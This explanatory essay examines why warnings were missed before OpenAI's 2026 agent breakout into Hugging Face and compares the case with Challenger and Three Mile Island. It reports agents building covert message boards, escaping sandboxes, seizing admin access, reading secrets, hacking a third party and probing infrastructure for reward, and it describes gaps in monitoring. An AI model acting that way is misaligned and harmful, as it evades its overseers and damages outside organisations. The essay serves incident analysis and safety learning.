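# Why safety warnings get missed inside AI developers: inexperience, staff turnover and reorganisation

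## What does it take for a safety warning to reach someone who can act?

Companies that build large AI models often have early evidence that a model is misbehaving or that a safeguard has stopped working. The evidence may be a log entry, an automated alert, an odd test result or an employee's worry. It prevents harm only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act, which does not always happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

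The worry is older than that incident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed organisational failure as one of four sources of AI catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive racing and loss of control over AIs. One of the failures it described was a company suppressing its own staff's concerns. Warnings can also be missed for more ordinary reasons. The person on duty may be new, the colleague who would have recognised the problem may have left, or the team that used to handle such problems may have merged with another. How much these three reasons explain, compared with other causes, is an open question.

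A warning sign is an observation, alert or stated concern that would justify checking or stopping an activity if someone understood it. An alert that deserves a look but turns out to be harmless still counts, and so does a sign that didn't look like a warning at the time. Investigators who know how an accident ended can pick out the one log entry that mattered, even though the people on shift could not, so any list of "missed warnings" depends partly on hindsight.

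### From sign to action

In an invented example, a developer is running an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The model is working as an AI agent, meaning that it uses software tools (here a command line and a code editor) to carry out a task in many steps. Its task is to repair some broken programs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. One night the log shows that the agent has opened the answer key, a file it should not have been able to read.

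Five things have to happen before that log entry does any good. A person or an automated monitor has to notice it among thousands of others. Someone then has to understand that the test score is now worthless and, more importantly, that the sandbox has a hole the agent could use for something else. That person has to escalate the warning, which means passing it to someone with more authority or the right expertise. The warning has to reach someone who holds the decision right, the recognised authority to pause, stop or restart the activity. Finally, that person has to act on it by stopping the run, closing the hole and finding out what else went through it before anyone restarts the evaluation.

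A different failure belongs to each step. The examples below are also invented.

| Step | Failure | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Undetected | Nobody has set up automated checks on overnight training runs, so nobody sees an agent copying passwords out of a configuration file. |
| Understood | Misread | An engineer sees that an agent has switched off its own logging, takes this for a bug in the test software and restarts the test. |
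| Passed on | Not passed on | A tester suspects that a model is underperforming on purpose but, unsure whether the pattern is real, leaves it out of the weekly summary. |
| Received by someone with the decision right | Sent to the wrong place | A researcher reports a leaking sandbox to the IT helpdesk, whose staff repair one machine and have no authority over the experiment. |
| Acted on | Heard and overruled | The executive in charge of a launch reads the safety team's request for a week's delay and releases the model on schedule. |

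Misreading a warning is probably the hardest of these failures to spot afterwards, because the record shows that an alert came in, someone responded and someone closed the ticket. An executive who overrules a warning may be reckless, or may have weighed it properly and judged the risk small, and the outcome alone does not settle which. Overruling also needs a different remedy, because better detection does not help a developer whose executives already hear the warnings and set them aside.

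### Who does what inside a large developer

OpenAI is the main example here because it has published more than most developers about its internal roles, though other developers divide the work differently. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three stages in a model's life. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and then it goes to outside customers. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the people best placed to notice problems change at each stage.

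At the research stage, those people are the researchers who run training and evaluations. Much of the training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find ways to earn the score that the designers never intended, and the staff watching the run have the first chance to notice. OpenAI runs some of its hacking evaluations without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the model's full ability. Because the model is supposed to attack software in these evaluations, it is harder to tell when an attack has gone somewhere it should not.

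Safety teams assess or reduce the risks of the developer's models. Some work on the models and others on how they are used. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that write the usage policies, monitor how models behave once customers have them, act against violations, and report what they learn to the safety teams working upstream. Like any hand-off, this reporting can fail.

Monitoring teams review and respond to alerts about what models are doing. One of their main tools is chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated review of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of unwanted behaviour such as cheating, deception or attempts to get round security. The chain of thought is the internal scratchpad where recent "reasoning models" write out their working, as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* explains. OpenAI points out that a model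 is easier to catch if it spells out its intention to cheat. Close monitoring at the level of tokens (words or pieces of words), which OpenAI now requires on its most capable training runs, takes about 20% extra computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Under the procedure that OpenAI set out in August 2026, chain-of-thought monitors notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from when concerning activity surfaces. Security staff, who protect the company's own systems, share the alerts with on-call responders, whose job is to answer alerts during a given shift. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.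 The procedure doesn't show whether responders do this in practice, especially in the middle of the night.

Roles are more formal at senior levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for models that could cause severe harm, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person they designate makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without the group's participation. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may reappoint them to keep some continuity of knowledge. It also appoints the chair, a post the company expects to rotate. Dangers that develop quickly can be fast-tracked to the group, and any employee may raise concerns about violations of the framework.

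A pause ordered by a company's leaders can cover far more than one experiment. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the executives. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's role as overseeing risk management. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse executives' decisions. But by OpenAI's own account, company leaders also brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Unless its members seek out information themselves, they depend largely on what has already reached the executives.

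Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that people several levels below senior management create, influence and observe risk, while managers at each level in between have reasons to report good news. Bad news can therefore be lost on the way up, and leaders who receive only a fraction of it will underestimate the risk. They draw this argument from risk management in other industries and offer no measurements from AI companies. They recommend naming a senior manager as the owner of each risk, keeping the executive who advises on and challenges decisions separate from the people who make them, letting auditors report directly to the board, and setting an escalation process in advance for risks that change fast.

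Even when all these roles are filled, a warning may not clearly belong to any one of them. OpenAI found that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident, and that recognising it may take people from alignment (the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend), safety, security and the later stages of training. The company therefore planned to specify which teams must join a response, and to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These were still plans in August 2026, which suggests that staff had not always had clear answers to these questions.

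The roles also keep changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, now describes the company's practices alongside the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August it was rewriting. Outsiders cannot be sure which teams exist. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

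### The arithmetic of hand-offs

Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds nine times out of ten. The share of warnings that get all the way through is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

or 59%. No single step looks bad, yet about four warnings in ten lead to nothing. If one step drops to 50% while the other four stay at 90%, the share falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.5 = 0.33, or 33%. Working backwards, a developer that wanted 90% of warnings to get through would need each step to succeed about 98% of the time. These rates are made up for illustration, and real ones would vary a great deal with the kind of warning.

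The total is the same whichever step is weak, but the developer gains far more by repairing that step than by improving another. With one step at 50%, making a different step perfect raises the total only from 33% to 36%, while restoring the weak step to 90% raises it to 59%. A company that buys better detectors will gain little if its main problem is that nobody knows who may stop a run.

Removing steps helps too. If the person who notices and understands an alert can also stop the activity, nobody has to pass the warning on or receive it. If each of the three remaining steps works 90% of the time, 73% of warnings get through. This is why it is attractive to let on-call responders end experiments themselves. The drawback is more unnecessary pauses, and too many false or unimportant alerts cause alarm fatigue, where people respond more slowly or weakly because they have seen so many.

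All of this assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next. Real warnings don't fit that assumption, because an obvious sign, such as a crashed server, tends to pass every step, while an ambiguous one is less likely to pass any of them. In the extreme case where the same tenth of warnings failed at every step, 90% would get through instead of 59%.

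More worryingly, the simple picture also fails when a single cause damages several steps at once. For example, a badly handled reorganisation might make people worse at understanding warnings, passing them on and getting them to the right person, reducing the success rate of each of those steps from 90% to 70%. The overall chance of a warning getting through would then be 0.9² × 0.7³ ≈ 28%. That is worse than halving the success rate of one step, but a manager who checked the steps one at a time would find none that had collapsed.

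### Where inexperience, turnover and reorganisation could do damage

Inexperience here means little practice with a particular system, task or organisation, so even an engineer with twenty years in the industry is inexperienced in the first month on a new monitoring team. Understanding a warning is the step most obviously at risk, because someone who has seen few normal runs has little to compare a strange one with. Noticing could suffer for the same reason, though a newcomer may also notice something that veterans stopped seeing long ago. A newcomer could also fail to pass a warning on because they don't know whom to tell or fear looking foolish over a false alarm.

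Turnover, the rate at which staff leave and are replaced, produces inexperience, but it can do harm even when the replacements are excellent. The person who left may have been the only one who remembered that the same alert appeared in March and what it turned out to be, or why a seemingly pointless rule exists. Losing that knowledge makes warnings harder to understand. Departures also cut personal connections, which matter because people often take a half-formed worry to a colleague they trust before they report it officially. While a senior post is empty, a warning may arrive on time but reach nobody with the authority to act on it.

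A reorganisation is a change in teams, reporting lines or responsibilities, including mergers and closures of teams. It could do the most harm between the point where someone notices a problem and the point where someone can act on it. Staff might send warnings to a channel that nobody reads any more, or two managers might each assume that the other now has the power to stop a run. Detection can also fail if the team that checked some class of alerts closes and nobody takes over the job. A reorganisation can also help warnings reach the right people, which was the aim of OpenAI's decision to centralise its incident response after July 2026.

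Inexperience, turnover and reorganisation tend to occur together. A company merges two teams, several people resign over it, and their replacements are new to the work. If one of those replacements then misreads an alert, an investigator could blame inexperience, turnover or the merger, and each answer would be partly right. The three causes are least useful for explaining why an executive understands a warning but decides to go ahead anyway. That executive may have been in the job for ten years, though it could still matter whether the person delivering the warning had been there long enough to be believed.

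## Which warnings did OpenAI have before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem on three earlier occasions. In late May, a team saw signs that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. On 27 June, security responders traced suspicious network traffic to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. Two days later, OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations.

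Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. OpenAI had reason to choose its words carefully, because attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence and Alabama's had subpoenaed it that week, according to WIRED. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so their work does not verify OpenAI's account of which staff knew what.

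### How a software store became a message board

The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store it hosted internally. Many sandboxes shared one Artifactory server and one login, and agents could also leave files there.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents came across such notes and started adding their own. Artifactory also had its own internet access for downloading packages, and by 26 May agents had found a way to make it fetch other things.

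| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff saw or did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Started a message board and reached the internet through Artifactory | In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
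| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, built a new board and collected Hugging Face logins | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research cloud | A security tool raised an alert; responders stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face |

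### Late May: a team sees the board

OpenAI's technical report has only one sentence on what the internal team observed around 26 May. The report does not name the team, explain how the team interpreted what it saw, or say whether anyone reported it. It does say that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know about it on 5 July.

Somebody noticed, but it isn't clear where the warning stopped. The team may not have understood it. Models often cheat on training tasks, usually by looking up an answer on a public website, and the team could have taken an agent's pleas for a missing file as another case of this. Or the team may have understood the problem and told research managers, who did not tell security. The published facts fit both explanations.

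Some commentators have claimed more than these facts show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that an OpenAI team saw the agents communicating and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone higher up. That may be right, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone made such a decision, and the team may not have realised there was one to make. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI knew about the internet access as early as late May. One of its teams did know, but that didn't help people elsewhere in the company who had to decide whether an evaluation was safe to run.

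This was probably the most valuable of the missed warnings, because it came while OpenAI was still training the kind of model that later led the attack. The agents that built a new board in July ran on a model trained while the old board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that, as the run went on, agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure and shared data with one another without permission. Some of the probing earned them reward. Closing the route in May would have removed some opportunities to learn these habits, though nobody has shown how different the finished model would have been.

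### 27 June: an alert that responders traced to its source

A month later, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside the research network. A port sweep tries to connect to many machines to see which ones answer, and intruders often use one to find their next target. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also found that its agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

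So the warning was noticed, and the responders got the main facts right during the investigation, but they seem to have misjudged what those facts meant. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible guess is that they expected a hacking test to produce traffic that looked like hacking. It is also possible that they saw the danger and judged it tolerable, in which case the failure was in the last step, acting on the warning. OpenAI says they "advised", but doesn't say who received this advice or who had the authority to decide.

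Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before the alert and created two accounts for themselves. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July, which suggests that the June responders did not know how far the agents had got. The first confirmed case of agents running their own add-on programs on the server came on 29 June. Stopping the evaluation on the day of the alert would have ended it two days before that, and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

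Eight days later, the leaders handling the July outage did not know the message board existed, so what the responders had learned about it had not reached them either. Researchers saw the board in May and security staff had to deal with its consequences, so a gap between the two groups may explain part of this. It can't explain all of it, because people responding to a security alert had identified the board in June.

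### 4–7 July: a quick repair of the wrong problem

Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. Responders found an unauthorised account, altered settings and add-ons that could run commands, which together suggested an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' logins and kept a copy of its storage. According to OpenAI's timeline, the security incident opened at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and a rebuilt server came online at 01:16 the next morning. The company also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

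This was a fast and fairly thorough response to a broken server. But OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. If the leaders did not know about the board, they had little reason to see the takeover as more than a test model exploiting a software flaw, and the obvious remedy was to fix the flaw. A leader who knew that supposedly isolated agents had been sharing their discoveries for weeks would also have had to consider that any agent that found another way out could tell the rest.

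That is more or less what happened. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the evaluations resuming, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old one only as a side effect. The agents got round the new restrictions by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw, so even a perfect repair of the original flaw would not have kept them in. OpenAI responded much more broadly after 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym completely, removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment and initially cut off all outgoing network traffic from the sandboxes.

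The leaders' own share of the fault is harder to judge. They acted promptly on what they knew, and two groups of staff had relevant knowledge that does not seem to have reached them. But the leaders had the old server's storage, and evaluations restarted less than two days after responders opened the incident. OpenAI's statement covers only the leaders, so some of the responders working under them may have known about the board. Either way, the warning reached people with authority, who acted on it without fully understanding it.

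Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has given a similar explanation. In a post on X quoted by WIRED, he wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the working theory that day was very different from what the company now knows. WIRED asked why staff who did know had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives responsible for security. An OpenAI spokesperson didn't explain why, but repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier, and said that its continuing work would lead to better coordination.

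WIRED also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why the alert came only on 5 July when the outage had begun on 4 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, responders noticed the unusual activity "during recovery", so staff may have first treated the outage as an ordinary breakdown and recognised a security problem only while repairing it. If so, the monitoring did not detect the takeover, and staff discovered it because the agents crashed the server.

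### 8–19 July: the evidence that nobody was reading

There was far more evidence to notice after 8 July. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the main new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alert about any of this while it was happening, so the failure here came before anyone had a warning to interpret or pass on.

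The main reason is that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. According to its post, OpenAI had been using such monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents. It describes the earlier effort in the technical report as focused on coding rather than research work. OpenAI does not explain in either account why hacking evaluations were not monitored this way.

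OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team before the break-in. When it replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system, the system produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is good evidence that the warning signs were detectable, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have caught them live, because the company already knew what to look for and had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. Even a live alert might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the evaluation carried on. The company has since adopted a pause rule to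 try to deal with this.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that intruders had been in its systems. OpenAI, a worried customer, got in touch the next day to find out whether its own data had been affected. It still did not know that its agents were responsible.

The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, six days too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and at 12:03 UTC a security tool flagged unusual use of login credentials linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during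 its own investigation.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, acknowledging only that one was possible. In an almost identical sentence in its post, the company wrote "should have", which acknowledges that it did less than it ought to have done. OpenAI was also more direct about the cause in the post, stating that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident.

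Most readers of the news will have seen the milder wording, which was quoted by Metz and Stone, WIRED, and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. In Sabin's own, blunter summary, OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The spokesperson who replied to WIRED also used the milder "could have".

Both versions include the defence that the warnings are easier to see in hindsight. This is fair for some of the evidence. Nobody could reasonably have predicted an attack on another company from a single note about a missing file, and OpenAI calls the July events the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation. The defence is much weaker for the internet access the team saw in May, which OpenAI itself describes as "disallowed". The environment was designed to keep agents offline, so the team didn't need hindsight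 to see that an agent getting online had broken its central safeguard.

### How OpenAI explains the incident

OpenAI's explanation is mostly about how the models behaved. They looked for ways to get a passing score without doing the task as intended, kept going when the task seemed impossible, talked through improvised channels, and took on goals that other agents suggested. They had plenty of reason to look for a way round ExploitGym, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

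The company also blames gaps in its safeguards. Besides the missing monitors, the evaluations lacked the instructions and software controls it uses in products such as ChatGPT. In OpenAI's later tests, adding ChatGPT's controls could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says it had tested the sandbox, which the agents escaped through a chain of previously unknown flaws.

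The technical report gives much less space to weak escalation, possibly because it was about technical lessons and OpenAI was reviewing its response processes separately. The part of the story most relevant to missed warnings therefore has the least detail.

Even so, OpenAI's admissions establish some of it. Different staff had different information, and the leaders of the July response lacked the information that would have changed what the rest meant. The rules for escalation were unclear enough that the company promised clearer ones. Its best tool for reading the agents' intentions was not running on the evaluations that mattered. I trust these admissions more than the company's claims about its new safeguards, because the admissions expose it to legal risk and do nothing for its reputation.

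### What remains unexplained

OpenAI has not explained why, between May and July, people who knew about the board did not tell the people who needed to know. In August it said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its detection and response. Its later disclosures have mostly concerned what the agents did. By early October it was working through about 50 petabytes of data on its agents' activity, had notified more than 100 organisations and expected the review to take months, according to *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. In November, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

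California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

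The suit also presents the July attack as part of a longer series. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If staff saw many such cases, they may have come to see them as routine, but the total doesn't show how many anyone noticed at the time. The allegations were unproven when the suit was filed.

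Bonta's account and OpenAI's are partly compatible, since a company in a hurry may also neglect its escalation rules, but they differ over whether the people in charge understood the danger. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about inadequate monitoring months before the attack. Those emails concerned the monitoring of tests in general, so executives could have received them even if they never heard about the message board.

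In its August accounts, OpenAI does not name turnover, inexperience or reorganisation as causes. Nor does it say how long the on-call staff of 27 June had been in their jobs, whether anyone from the late-May team had since left, or whether reporting lines had changed that spring. The reported July upheaval in OpenAI's safety leadership came too late to explain why the May and June warnings did not lead to action, although it could have affected later events.

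Inexperience is the hardest of the three to rule out. Nobody at OpenAI, including its most senior responders, can have had much practice with large groups of agents that secretly cooperate. That is a different problem from putting junior people on call, and hiring veterans would not have solved it. Staffing might also have mattered, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, when many companies have fewer experienced people at hand. But three dates are too few to support a conclusion, and responders did stop the evaluation on 19 July, a Sunday.

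## Why were warnings missed before earlier industrial disasters?

Different groups at OpenAI each knew part of what its agents were doing in the summer of 2026, but nobody put the parts together in time. Sociologists had found a similar pattern in coal mining and spaceflight decades earlier. In the 1970s Barry Turner, a British sociologist, read the reports of public inquiries into disasters and noticed that there had always been warnings beforehand. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how this changed the study of accidents. Until then, explaining an accident had been a job for engineers, who worked out which part had broken. If experts had overlooked signals they could have understood, someone also had to explain why.

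### Turner and the incubation of disasters

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the inquiries into three disasters. One was Aberfan, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a Welsh village school in 1966 and killed 144 people. He found that organisations held rigid beliefs about where danger lay and neglected complaints from outsiders. Often a more visible problem, a "decoy", also drew attention away from the one that mattered.

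In his 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*, Turner called the time when warnings build up before a disaster the incubation period. Events accumulate that contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards, but nobody revises those beliefs because nobody has noticed the events or understood what they mean. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, later used this model to argue that accidents such as Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal came from technology and organisation interacting, rather than from either alone.

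Turner wanted to know what stops people from getting and using advance warning. In *Disaster Incubation*, Ansell repeats a five-part summary of Turner's answer by Hopkins, another sociologist of accidents. Sometimes nobody has the information. Sometimes people have it but don't see its importance, or hold separate pieces that nobody puts together, or keep bad news from senior managers. Sometimes the information doesn't fit the categories people use.

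Two of these explanations, that information was scattered and that people had no category for it, fit what happened at OpenAI in 2026. The flaw that responders fixed in July also looks like one of Turner's decoys, because it drew attention away from the agents' habit of cooperating.

The weakness of Turner's model is that almost any disaster will fit one of its five answers. It lists good places to look, but it gives a manager no way to tell an organisation in which a disaster is incubating from one that has only the usual unresolved problems. Ansell also reports a different criticism from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, who thinks Turner still looks too hard for a broken component. Dekker argues that organisations can drift away from safe practice simply by adapting to competing demands, without anything in particular breaking.

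### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Its two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. One of those joints leaked. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, managers first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

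| Date | What engineers learned | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| From 1977 | Early tests suggested that pressure opened the joint instead of tightening it. | Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not accept that the design had a serious flaw. NASA did not accept its own engineers' view that the design was unacceptable. |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. | They kept flying. |
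| December 1982 | They could not count on the second O-ring to seal if the first failed. | NASA classed the joint as "Criticality 1", a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Flights went on. |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past O-rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). | They judged the risk acceptable. |
| July 1985 | On a flight that April, a first ring had failed and gas had eroded the second. | Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying, and then regularly waived it. |
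| 27 January 1986 | Thiokol's engineers warned that the next morning's cold could make the O-rings fail. | Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. |

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent most of a decade studying the records of these decisions. She first tested whether managers had broken safety rules to keep the launch on schedule. A reviewer quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* noted that her findings challenged some of the conclusions she had set out to confirm. Some of what looked like rule-breaking was allowed. For example, waiving a launch constraint was an established procedure with its own paperwork.

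Vaughan found a repeating cycle. When a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, staff formally acknowledged the risk, analysed the damage and found a technical reason to accept it. The shuttle then flew again without disaster, and the accepted damage became the baseline for the next flight. The original design allowed for no erosion, but after a few rounds the engineers were asking only whether the latest erosion was worse than before. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the standard because it has not yet led to disaster.

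The second O-ring made the risk of launching Challenger easier to accept. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the launch decision relied partly on the idea that the backup ring would hold. As an invented example, if each ring fails once in 100 flights and the failures are independent, both rings fail together once in 10,000 flights. But if the same cold morning stiffens both rings, the joint fails nearly as often as a single ring would, so the backup adds little safety.

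By the final evening the burden of proof had also reversed. NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but that evening the people urging caution had to show that it was unsafe (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*). The engineers had too little cold-weather data to do so.

Information also failed to reach senior officials. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Rogers Commission found Jesse Moore, the NASA official who headed the flight readiness review, did not know Mulloy had imposed and then waived the launch constraints. The Commission was also surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the evening before the launch. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way hierarchy and the division of labour keep such information apart, even when nobody is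 hiding anything.

The Commission was harder on the managers than Vaughan was. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Vaughan thought most of them sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. Her account is more convincing for the years of erosion, when both engineers and managers accepted the damage, than for the evening before the launch. That evening, engineers understood the danger and said so, but the people with the authority to decide overruled them.

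Vaughan's account is hard to reconcile with blaming missed warnings on inexperience. The people who accepted O-ring erosion knew the most about O-rings, and their experience of safe flights misled them. A new engineer who knew only that the design allowed no erosion might have been more alarmed. Turnover can bring in people who haven't yet grown used to the deviation, but it can also remove those who remember the original standard.

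### Perrow's accidents without warning signs

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought some accidents had no meaningful warning signs. He developed the argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In Downer's account, moisture leaked from a blocked filter and tripped the valves that controlled the cooling water. Backup valves happened to be shut, but a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator misled them. None of these faults was remarkable. Plants have blocked filters and misplaced tags all the time, and staff could not keep a plant running if they treated each one as an emergency.

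Perrow's point was about numbers. Suppose that a plant has a billion possible combinations of small faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring during the plant's life. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Each combination is too unlikely to plan for, yet some such accident is more likely than not. Perrow called these "normal accidents", meaning that they are inevitable in certain systems, although they may be rare.

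Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly and automatically leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department won't stop the physics department from working. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that adding safety devices to such a system can make matters worse, because each device is another part that interacts with the rest, and that the only sure protection is not to build the system.

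If Perrow is right, there is a limited class of accidents for which it makes no sense to ask who missed the warning. Downer stresses that the small faults behind these accidents stand out from countless similar ones only afterwards. Perrow did not include Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl in this class.

Even Three Mile Island is a disputed example of an unforeseeable accident. Barkett and colleagues read it as a case of normalised deviance, in which operators had handled minor anomalies with informal workarounds for years. The coincidence of valves and tags may have been unforeseeable, but there had been a fairly direct warning about the confusion that turned it into a meltdown. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and confused the operators there in much the same way. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote a memo urging clearer instructions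 for operators, but it did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

### Organisations that catch small failures

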